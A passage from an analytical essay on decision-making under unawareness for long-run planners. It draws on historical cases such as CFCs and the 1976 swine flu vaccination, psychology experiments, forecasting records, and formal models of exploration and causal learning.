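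This reply works for someone who has no evidence about surprises. But the advocate has already made several discoveries, some encouraging and some not, so she would have to show that the evidence they provide about the remaining ones cancels out exactly.

For many decisions, though, the balance needn't be exact. With a credence of 0.9 in the known events, the policymaker should deploy as long as *d* is above −90, so *d* only has to be "not too far from zero". Rough symmetry is much less useful in long-run decisions, where the unknown effects may be far larger than the known ones.

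### Are the known effects a fair sample?

Suppose the policymaker has thought of ten considerations about geoengineering, and seven favour it. If these were a random sample from a very large number, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all considerations that favour it would run from about 35% to 93%. Even a random sample of ten would therefore be too small to show whether most considerations are favourable. The count also doesn't reflect how much each one matters.

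The sample is probably not fair either. People usually propose an act because they have noticed a benefit, so benefits get onto the list early. If the policymaker is twice as likely to notice a favourable consideration as an unfavourable one, a list of seven favourable and three unfavourable considerations implies that 54% of all considerations are favourable. If she is three times as likely, the figure is 44%, and most of the considerations she has missed count against the act.

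Other biases have the opposite effect. Critics win attention by finding objections, and researchers who share an education may all overlook the same advantages. One can correct for a bias of known size, but DiGiovanni points out that nobody knows the combined size or direction of all these biases. Anyone who corrects for the known ones and treats the rest as zero is again assuming that unknown effects cancel.

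Extrapolation is more reasonable when a planner knows how her list came about. An engineer whose checklist comes from investigations of every bridge collapse in a country has a sample that doesn't depend on who wanted the bridges built. Someone listing the effects of geoengineering has no comparable sample.

### Learning from earlier decisions

Grant and Quiggin (2012) prove in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that, in their standard model of awareness, a person can never believe she is unaware of something, because her language covers only the possibilities she has thought of. She can come to suspect that she has missed something only by induction from experience.

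Their rule is that past experience supports a claim if the person believes it was true at some time and doesn't believe it was ever false. "There is something I haven't thought of" meets this condition after one surprise and always will, because she can never establish that it was false. The rule gives her a good reason to expect surprises, but she can't use it to predict how many there will be or whether they will be good or bad.

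She also needs to know when she can stop worrying about surprises. Grant and Quiggin suggest that she treat a decision as a "small world", in Savage's sense, if it is simple enough. For example, she may have noticed that she became aware of every relevant possibility at least a certain number of moves before it arose. If her current problem will end within that number of moves, she can reasonably assume that she has thought of everything that matters. Steele and Stefánsson likewise advise agents to expect surprises in situations that resemble those where they were surprised before, or that exceed a certain level of complexity.

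Whether surprises tend to be good or bad depends on the field. In pure research they are usually good, since people do research to discover things. Suppose a safe development project is worth 0 and three research projects look worse, at −2, −4 and −9, counting only foreseeable results. Grant and Quiggin consider a rule that funds the best-looking research project if its expected loss is no more than a fixed limit, say 5. They show that this rule beats always choosing the safe project if discoveries add more than 5 on average and the better-looking projects also tend to bring better surprises.

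Grant and Quiggin (2012) reason the other way about projects that might damage the environment. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, they defend the precautionary principle by arguing that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will understate the harm from poorly understood projects.

The two arguments conflict when a decision belongs to both fields. For example, a small trial of reflective particles in the stratosphere is both research and a release of chemicals into the environment. A planner who wants to learn from similar decisions must first decide which similarities matter, and she may lack the concept she needs to do that.

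Grant and Quiggin accept that nobody can check such a rule while making the decision. Someone who is aware of more has to judge it, such as the planner herself later. A research council, for example, can look back over hundreds of grants.

### The record of new technologies

In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for use in refrigerators, where they replaced poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock, who had detected one of them in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that their presence there posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases were so stable that they would survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys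 ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of CFCs.

Extrapolation would have given the wrong answer here, since the same property made CFCs safe in a kitchen and dangerous in the stratosphere. But the treaty that governments signed to protect the ozone layer also brought a pleasant surprise. It has considerably slowed global warming, because CFCs trap a great deal of heat.

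Biological pest control has a similarly mixed record. In Australia, the prickly pear moth left native plants alone because the country has no native cacti. In 1957 people released the same moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti. Anyone using Australia's success to predict what would happen after the Nevis release would have needed to know why the moth had been safe in Australia.

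In some of the best-known cases of "unforeseen" harm, somebody foresaw the harm and others didn't listen. Sugar researchers released the cane toad in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging the cane. It had little effect on the beetles, and its poison has killed large numbers of native predators. The entomologist Walter Froggatt had warned at the time that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit.

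Technologies have also brought enormous benefits that hardly anyone predicted. Steele and Stefánsson mention the scientists who first sent information between computers in the late 1960s, when the machines were the size of small houses. Few imagined then that people would have access to most of human knowledge from a device in their pockets.

### Counting false alarms

Famous cases can't show how often surprises are bad, because people remember them for being surprising. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies covering 1896 to 2000, has this problem. In every case, people had early warnings of a danger and took no preventive action. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones.

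Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works. They then applied a definition from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Under that definition, a case counts only if a regulator acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk wasn't real.

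Only four cases passed:

- the American programme of vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- limits on the irradiation of food
- extra planting of maize in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, cases where the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

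Hansen and Tickner examined 88 accusations that a precaution was unnecessary, and four held up. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings, but their count shows only that critics of regulation often choose poor examples. Estimating the share of precautions that were unnecessary would require following up a random sample of precautions. The paper's definition of a false alarm is also strict. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism isn't on the list because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

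The swine flu case is also useful because the officials were reasoning from past surprises. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had fallen ill with a new strain, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. According to one theory, epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. According to another, dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and the great epidemic of 1918 had been nearly sixty years earlier. The experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination.

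About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It struck about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what people knew, and they are probably right. But all three patterns came from a handful of epidemics, and the officials' precaution caused a harm they had not expected.

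The review provides little evidence about unimagined possibilities, because it covers only alarms about dangers that somebody had already named. Nobody has made a comparable count of the good and bad effects that no one had thought of when a technology was introduced.

### The record of science

Scientists keep better records of their past beliefs, and philosophers have used these records to argue that today's theories will also be replaced. Grant and Quiggin compare their own inductive argument with Larry Laudan's 1981 argument that a theory's success is no evidence of its truth, since many successful theories have turned out to be false. But they allow that a person's model may gradually approach the truth as the person's awareness grows.

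In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that present-day scientists are probably missing serious alternatives to their theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. This is a good method only if they have thought of the true theory, and Stanford argues that in the past they often hadn't. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that children resemble their parents because particles from all over the parent's body collect in the reproductive organs. He didn't consider that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material, an idea that also fitted his evidence.

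Ludwig Fahrbach replied in 2011 that Stanford and others draw their examples from too early a period. The amount of scientific work has doubled every fifteen to twenty years, so scientists have done about 80% of it since 1950. The best theories of that time, such as the theory that matter consists of atoms, have hardly changed since. Most of the record is therefore stable if we weight it by the amount of work rather than by the number of years.

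K. Brad Wray objected that science has been growing at a similar rate for centuries, so earlier scientists could have said the same just before their own theories fell. Stanford adds that modern scientists depend on grants and peer review, which reward cautious proposals, so recent theories may have lasted partly because fewer people try to replace them. Fahrbach's argument still has some force, because recent theories have survived far more tests than those of 1900 had. It is most persuasive for well-tested claims, such as the composition of water, and least persuasive for new fields that interest long-run planners.

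A plan can also still work after the theory behind it is replaced. Engineers still use Newton's physics to build bridges, though physicists replaced it a century ago. A planner needs to know how often a new theory reverses practical advice, as the discovery that cholera travels in water did for the London sewers. Such reversals must be rarer than changes of theory, but neither side in this debate has counted them.

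### Experiments on what people leave out

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of possibilities is incomplete. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches. The failure was a car that won't start, and the full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the ignition, and a catch-all called "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would contain the cause. Other groups received a tree with three branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged to "all other problems", so its estimated share should have risen by the total for the three missing branches.

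| Branches removed | Catch-all in full tree | Catch-all in shortened tree | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People assigned less than a third of the missing probability correctly and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Experienced car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

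Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested in 1988 that people may stretch the remaining labels to cover what is missing, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. Some of the shift would then come from how people read the labels rather than from failing to notice that something is missing. But this can hardly explain the whole result, since few people would count vandalism as a fuel-system problem.

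The experiment is good evidence that planners give catch-alls too little credence. It doesn't show that they assign catch-alls values that are too high or too low, because a car that won't start is equally annoying whatever the cause. The causes left off the list were ones people would have recognised at once, such as the ignition, but people who overlook those are unlikely to do better with causes for which they have no concept.

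In 2020 Christoph Becker and colleagues tested Karni and Vierø's rule that a discovery should leave the ratios between old credences unchanged. In two experiments, participants stated their beliefs before and after an event they had not foreseen. On average they didn't depart systematically from the rule, although they made well-known errors when they updated on ordinary evidence. This suggests that the rule describes people fairly well in simple cases, where the new possibility gives no information about the old ones.

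The evidence on whether surprises make people more cautious is mixed. Friederike Mengel and colleagues found in 2016 that people who had dealt with lotteries whose outcomes they didn't fully know were more averse to risk in later choices, even when they knew all the odds. A year later, Wenjun Ma and Burkhard Schipper had participants choose between a lottery and a sure sum in three rounds. Only the second round differed between groups, with some groups not shown all of the lottery's outcomes. Ma and Schipper found no significant effect on choices in the last round. If surprises do change people's attitudes, they may do so whether or not the next decision resembles the last, so a planner's dread is weak evidence about *d*.

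### Long-range forecasts

Forecasting records offer a more direct test of foresight. The longest cover only a few decades.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the early results of a forecasting tournament it had held in 2022. The typical *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical specialist had expected 2030. It happened in July 2025. People who did better on the early questions didn't give noticeably different odds of human extinction from those who did worse, so their success doesn't help us decide which long-range view to trust.

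Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, on slow-moving subjects chosen to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the time span lengthened on the subjects where expertise hadn't helped in the short run. Foresight over 25 years is therefore possible in some fields, and short-range results provide some evidence of which ones.

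In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002. Judges rated fewer than half of the innovations as good forecasts that came true on time, but the figure for computers and communications was about 80%.

All three studies score answers to questions that somebody thought of asking. A forecaster in 1967 could have got every item on Kahn and Wiener's list right and still missed the developments that mattered most, and the score wouldn't show it. To measure unawareness, one would have to start from what turned out to be important and check how much of it was on anyone's list.

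### Does any of this reach the far future?

Greaves and MacAskill imagine a medieval longtermist who backs the violent spread of Christianity and never thinks of science, which suggests that people badly misjudge what will matter. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who promotes peace and cooperative institutions, which suggests that some aims remain worthwhile even when people fail to foresee most of what is coming. Each is a single invented case, chosen by someone who knew how history had gone. Examples that point the other way are easy to find. Around 1267 the friar Roger Bacon urged the Pope to support mathematics and experiment, partly to strengthen the Church against its enemies, and in 1800 many well-meaning people hoped to improve the world through conquest.

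Both examples also depend on the assumption that people today can tell how things turned out. In the 2020s, peace and science look like good causes. But if technology causes a catastrophe in the next century, someone looking back may think the medieval longtermist did less harm by ignoring science than he would have by promoting it.

DiGiovanni accepts Tomasik's case as evidence but thinks it is weak. Human welfare over the past two centuries depended mainly on economic and social forces acting on people with familiar needs, so it isn't surprising that peace stayed useful. The value of the far future, however, may depend on how superintelligent machines settle space, or on civilizations elsewhere. A little evidence that peace is good doesn't settle the matter when nobody can weigh the much larger considerations on each side.

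He draws a gloomier lesson from the record, because people who try to do good on a large scale have repeatedly found considerations that change whether an action seems helpful or harmful overall. For example, campaigners who tell the public how intelligent farm animals are may persuade some people to eat chickens instead of pigs, and so increase the number of animals that suffer. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged people to found companies that build it. Altruists have also kept finding larger groups to care about, from the world's poor to farm animals, wild animals and future generations, and each discovery made earlier calculations seem to cover only a small part of the total.

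An obvious objection is that if the past is too unlike the far future to support Tomasik's optimism, it should also be too unlike it to show that more reversals are coming. DiGiovanni can answer that he needs the record only to show that present estimates are unstable, while Tomasik needs it to show which acts will turn out well. That answer is fair, but it makes the rate of reversals important. If only one confident judgement in fifty turned out to have the wrong sign, a planner could reasonably act on hers. She can't estimate that rate from DiGiovanni's examples, because he chose cases in which opinion had changed or might change and didn't count those in which it had stayed the same.

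Even if we knew the rate of reversals, we would also need to know their size. Suppose an act looks worth +10, but there is a chance *r* that an undiscovered consideration makes it harmful. If the harm would be 10, the act is still worth doing on average when *r* is below 1/2, but if the harm would be 30, *r* must be below 1/4.

### Tests that would help

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have counted how often established practices are reversed. Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than the one it had replaced or than doing less, and 138 confirmed the practice. The rate among all medical practices is probably lower, since researchers are more likely to test the ones they doubt.

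Some of these practices were useless rather than harmful, but medicine also has clear cases of treatments that were expected to help but did harm. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but they increased deaths overall. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

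Historians and forecasters could extend this kind of count to fields where reversals are rare, such as bridge building, and to others where they seem common, such as nutrition or animal welfare. They would need to pick past decisions at random, for instance from patents or Acts of Parliament, rather than from lists of disasters. One team could apply three methods to the documents of the time, with everything later hidden: assuming that unknown effects cancel, extrapolating from the known effects, and using the record of similar decisions. A second team, working separately, would record which judgements later changed sign, when, and by how much. A long-run planner could put more trust in a method that also did well where reversals were frequent and slow to appear, since one that did well only in bridge building would be of little use to them.

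The most informative result would be how the rate of reversals changes with time. If about 10% of decisions had changed sign after ten years, 20% after fifty and 22% after two hundred, a planner would have some reason to trust her judgement over the next few centuries, provided they resembled the last few. If the rate kept climbing towards 50%, the fact that an act looks good today would be almost no evidence that it will look good to her distant successors.

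## Can an agent find out what it is missing?

A planner whose concepts are inadequate can still do well if she discovers what is missing in time to act on it. Computer scientists and economists have studied when exploring leads to such discoveries, mostly in models much simpler than any real long-run plan.

### An agent that can explore

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action. Researchers already had algorithms that learn to act almost optimally in any MDP, provided the agent knows which actions are available.

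*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops that condition. The agent knows only some of its actions and realises there may be others. It has an extra move, "explore", which may reveal a new one. Someone playing a video game without reading the instructions is in this position, and so is a mathematician looking for a new method of proof.

Let D(t) be the chance that the *t*th attempt succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and every earlier attempt has failed. D rises for someone looking for the power button on a phone, because each failure rules out a place. It stays constant for someone who tests items at random from a finite list. It may fall for the mathematician, who grows less hopeful as the search goes on. The chance of finding nothing in *t* attempts is:

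(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t)) ≤ e^−[D(1) + D(2) + … + D(t)]

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the chance of failure shrinks to zero, and the agent can learn to act almost optimally. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, some chance of failure remains however long the agent explores. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal reward, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

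Two discovery rates that look similar at first have very different results:

| Attempts | Chance of having found the action if D(t) = 1/(t + 1) | Chance if D(t) = 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% |
| 99 | 99% | 49.5% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 49.95% |

The first rate sums to infinity and the second to a finite number, so the second searcher's chance of success never exceeds one half.

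Learning can be slow even when the sum is infinite. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) restate that the agent can learn in polynomial time if and only if the sum after T attempts grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln T, the natural logarithm of T. Polynomial time means roughly that the time needed stays manageable as the problem grows. The first rate in the table just meets this condition. If the sum grows only like ln(ln T), learning can take exponentially long. For example, if the chance of failure after *t* attempts were 1/ln *t*, the agent would need about 10⁴³ attempts to be 99% sure of success.

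Halpern and colleagues propose an optimistic learning algorithm, which treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward. This leads it to try those actions. In each state, it also explores for missing actions until the chances of finding one on each attempt add up to a high enough total. To be 99% sure of finding a missing action in one state, the total must reach ln 100, or about 4.6. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, that takes 47 attempts.

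The agent has to know D to know when to stop. A planner can't tell from years of failed searching whether the sum of her future chances is finite, because that depends on attempts she hasn't made.

The agent also needs to know how D depends on the number of actions still missing. Halpern and colleagues usually assume that having more undiscovered actions makes it easier to find one, in which case their algorithm doesn't need to know how many there are. They also give an example without this assumption, in which the chance of finding one on attempt *t* is 1/(t + j) when *j* actions are missing. If the agent knows that at most 10 are missing, 990 attempts make it 99% sure of finding one. If it knows no upper limit, then after *t* failures there might still be 9*t* missing actions, since with that many it had a 90% chance of finding nothing. In the example, the best of those actions could be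 worth ten times as much as anything the agent has found.

The usual assumption suits a search for useful moves in a game, but it is less plausible for concepts that build on one another. When a field is missing many ideas, people may not yet be able to reach any of them.

### Revising a false picture of cause and effect

The mill owner of the 1830s was missing a consequence of an action he took every day, rather than an action. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study this kind of mistake in *Unintended Consequences*. Their agent assigns probabilities to several *causal models*, each a set of equations specifying which variables affect which others. In each period she sets some variables, observes the results, and updates her probabilities in the ordinary way.

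Sometimes she observes something that every model she believes in rules out. Ordinary updating then fails because it would require dividing by zero. The theory therefore specifies what she would believe after each possible observation, including those she gives zero probability. She needn't know what those beliefs would be.

In one of their examples, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty makes people hunt cobras, which reduces their number. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the money and some escape, so the actual payoff is −5. His model can't explain the extra cobras, so he replaces it and withdraws the bounty.

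Their other example is an invented tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing that the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe values a day with the ritual at 9 and expects a day without it to be worth 0. Every morning the sun rises, as both the tribe's model and the true one predict. This is a *steady state*, in which the agent's action is the best one given her beliefs, and its results never change those beliefs. A precaution that nobody omits may also be unnecessary without anyone finding out, since people see only what happens when they take it.

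A forward-looking agent might skip the ritual once to see what happens. Halpern and colleagues allow for this by giving each action a value with two parts:

value of an action = expected payoff now + δ × expected value of the best choice next time, given what the action reveals

Here δ is a discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. Suppose that a day with sunrise and no ritual would be worth 10, and that if the sun failed to rise, the tribe could bring it back the next day by resuming the ritual. With a δ of 0.99, skipping the ritual once is worthwhile if the tribe thinks the sun has more than about an 8% chance of rising anyway. With a δ of 0.9, the chance has to be above 47%. But the tribe in the example thinks there is no chance of this, so it sees no value in the experiment however patient it is.

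When chance plays no part in the results, the agent's beliefs eventually stop changing, because each change eliminates at least one of a finite number of models. The agent may still settle on a false model, as the tribe does.

When chance does play a part, they may never settle. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right. She is sure that one option pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay off 50%. If she keeps choosing right, she becomes convinced that right is the worse option and switches to left. The same thing happens there, so she goes back and forth forever, and she never sees anything that her models rule out. Long-run planners usually have noisy evidence too, so they can't count on a surprise as clear as the governor's.

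The theory describes how the governor moves to a better model once the old one fails, but not how he thinks of the new one. Halpern and colleagues assume that he adopts the true model. Doctors who saw patterns of cholera that miasma couldn't explain had no such model available to adopt.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete. She assigns each action a probability ξ of producing something inexplicable, and assigns a value v\* to such a discovery. Suppose her best familiar option is worth 10 and has no chance of producing anything inexplicable, while an experiment has a ξ of 0.1 and is worth 6 if nothing inexplicable happens. The experiment is then better if v\* is above 46. If the familiar option were worth only 7, v\* would need to be above 16, so she is more willing to experiment when her known options are poor. But v\* and ξ are as hard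 to justify as the value and credence of a catch-all column, and she needs them to decide whether to explore, before she has learned anything by exploring.

### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an entry in the 2026 competition on cluelessness, uses simulations to argue that people who suspend judgement should explore. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, wrote all of the argument, text and code. The forum user who posted the entry chose the line of criticism, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

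In the first simulation, an agent has ten projects and a safe option worth 0. Each project's value per step comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half the projects are harmful. When the agent tries a project, it sees the project's value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Each run lasts 500 steps, and the results are averages over 300 runs.

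| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | has a single set of probabilities and favours projects that look good | about 661 |
| Free-picking | has a range of probabilities and picks at random among options that nothing clearly beats | about 670 |
| Defaulting | has the same range, but acts only if a project looks better than the safe option under every set of probabilities | 0 |
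| Random | picks any project | near 0 |

An agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 770. The free-picking agent began with 11 options it couldn't rank, and had fewer than two left on average by step 100 and one by the end. The defaulting agent never acted in any run. Its range for each project initially spanned zero, and it could narrow a range only by trying the project. In a harsher version, with projects that were harmful on average and noisier feedback, the two learning agents still did well and the defaulting agent still scored 0.

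The simulation is good evidence that incomparability does little harm when an agent gets quick feedback and is willing to try things. But the feedback in the simulation measures exactly what the agent cares about. An altruist who funds a project sees only some of its effects over a few years, not its total effect on everyone who will ever live.

A second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, an agent that acted on a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss. The program guaranteed this by making the guess independent of the truth. *The Learning Trap* therefore concedes that the case for suspending judgement is correct for decisions like this one.

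Its main argument is about policies rather than single acts. Staying in a familiar field yields 1 per step. An unfamiliar field yields 2 per step with probability *p*, and otherwise causes a single loss of *c*, after which the agent goes back to the familiar field. Over T steps, exploring is better if *p* is above this threshold:

p\* = (1 + c) / (T + 1 + c)

With a loss of 50, the threshold falls quickly as T grows:

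| Number of steps (T) | Exploring is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

An agent who can say only that *p* lies between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if she has 500 steps. She doesn't need a precise probability, because exploring is better for every value in that range.

DiGiovanni raised three objections in the comments. First, he had never said that people should default to inaction. Second, exploring usually reveals *some* new considerations, but the argument requires it to reveal every consideration that could change whether an act is good. Third, nobody knows T. If T could be anything from 10 to 500, the threshold could be anything from 0.84 to 0.09, and a range for *p* of 0.15 to 0.9 no longer shows whether *p* is above the threshold.

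dan.pandori accepted that the first objection was fair. On the second, the reply was that any new information should at least rule out some acts, and that the remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn. That is true of the simulated projects, where each observation narrows the range. In real cases a discovery can widen it, as when the advocate for digital minds realises that her campaign might help a hostile AI.

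### What becoming aware is worth

Learning that something could happen is different from learning whether it will. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) compares the benefits of the two.

Suppose wet and dry summers are equally likely, but a farmer has thought only of wet ones. She plants everything for a wet summer and harvests 2 if it is wet and 0 if it is dry, for an average of 1. If she knew each year which summer was coming, she would always harvest 2, a gain of 1. Part of that gain comes from realising that summers can be dry (the value of awareness), and the rest from then getting a reliable forecast (the value of information).

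| The farmer's options | Average harvest once she is aware of both kinds of summer | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each field can be planted for only one kind of summer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Some crops do fairly well in both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A very cheap measure protects the crop in a dry summer | almost 2 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

Quiggin proves that the two values always add up to the same total if the best harvest in each kind of summer is held fixed. With more than two possibilities, the total is Σ π(1 − π)y\*, where π is the probability of each possibility and y\* is the most she could harvest if she prepared only for that one.

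He assumes that the farmer doesn't mind risk. If she does, awareness accounts for a larger share of the gain in the first row, because she can now divide her fields and be sure of harvesting 1. For example, if the value of a harvest to her is its square root, awareness is worth 0.29 and information 0.41. If she dislikes risk more, so that the value is the fourth root, awareness is worth 0.41 and information 0.19.

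Awareness can also be worth nothing if the farmer has overlooked the difference between wet and dry summers, rather than forgotten that dry ones occur. She might then consider only plans that give the same harvest every year. In this example, one of those plans is already the best she can do on average without a forecast.

For a long-run planner, this suggests that research into unknown dangers is most useful when cheap protection is likely to exist. If preventing any one new danger would take her whole budget, discovering more of them helps little until she knows which are real. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can even have negative value for someone with limited awareness, because he may misinterpret what he learns as his awareness changes.

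### When feedback is slow and mistakes are permanent

The agent in the 2010 model aims for a high average reward over unlimited time, so mistakes in the first thousand years hardly affect its score. A planner usually has a deadline, after which a discovery comes too late. The sum of the discovery chances before that deadline limits her risk of missing what she needs. If the sum reaches 4.6, the risk is at most 1%, but if it reaches only 1, the risk could be as high as 37%. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and takes 50 years to show results, the 47 attempts that make her 99% sure take 2,350 years when made one after another.

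Sometimes, though, theory and small experiments reveal a danger before the damage is obvious. Tyndall's experiments on carbon dioxide came decades before anyone detected the warming caused by burning coal, and Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs 11 years before other scientists reported the ozone hole. These cases are probably the best evidence that research can repair a plan in time. But while governments acted on CFCs within 13 years of the warning, the world was still burning huge amounts of coal more than a century after Tyndall's experiments.

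Exploring is much harder to justify when a mistake is permanent. Suppose that, if the tribe's belief were true, skipping the ritual would stop the sun from ever rising again. Skipping it would then be worthwhile only if the tribe, however patient, were more than 90% sure that the sun would rise anyway. The Learning Trap's threshold changes in a similar way. If a bad result in the unfamiliar field ended everything of value, exploring would be worth 2*p*T and staying would be worth T, so *p* would have to be above 0.5 whether T was ten or ten million. A long enough future does outweigh any fixed loss, as the essay argues, but the loss from extinction or a permanent tyranny grows with the length of the future.

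The search can also do damage. In the 2010 model, exploring takes time but leaves the agent in the same state, like thinking about a chess move. Rong and colleagues apply the model to robots, for which most untried actions are useless or harmful. A helicopter that tries random control movements will usually crash. They count a robot as aware of an action if its programmers supplied it or the robot has simulated it, so the robot can make many of its mistakes in simulation. A humanoid robot using this approach learned several ways of walking, forwards and backwards, some unlike a human gait.

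Simulation works for walking because engineers understand the relevant physics. A climate model can likewise reveal unexpected results of the processes it includes, but not the effects of a process nobody has included. The policymaker considering geoengineering could try a small release of particles instead, but some effects may appear only at full scale, and testing at that scale would mean deploying it.

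Even safe, frequent feedback may concern the wrong thing. More years of watching refrigerators run safely on CFCs would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

### What would settle the question

The two sides in the Learning Trap discussion disagree about what counts as evidence. dan.pandori would take unawareness more seriously if people's short- and medium-term predictions were poor, and asked what DiGiovanni could observe tomorrow that would convince him that long-run consequences can be known. Good short-range forecasts alone shouldn't convince DiGiovanni, since they cover only questions somebody thought to ask.

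A more useful test would measure how often people discover a serious harm while they can still prevent most of it. Historians could take a random sample of past technologies and record when people began to cause each harmful effect, when someone first identified it, and when it became too late to avoid most of the damage. They should also record whether people found it through theory, a small experiment or the harm itself. Planners would have good reason to rely on research if theory and small experiments usually gave enough warning, even in new fields, but research would offer little protection against permanent mistakes if people mostly learned from the harm itself.

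An experiment could show how many effects people fail to notice, which history can't. One team could build a simulated world with hidden mechanisms, some of which cause permanent damage after a long delay. Other teams would manage that world with a limited research budget and no list of what to look for. Because the designers would know everything they had hidden, they could count both the mechanisms the managers found and the ones they missed. They could then vary the length of the delay and test whether the managers who best predicted the next few years also found the hidden dangers in time.
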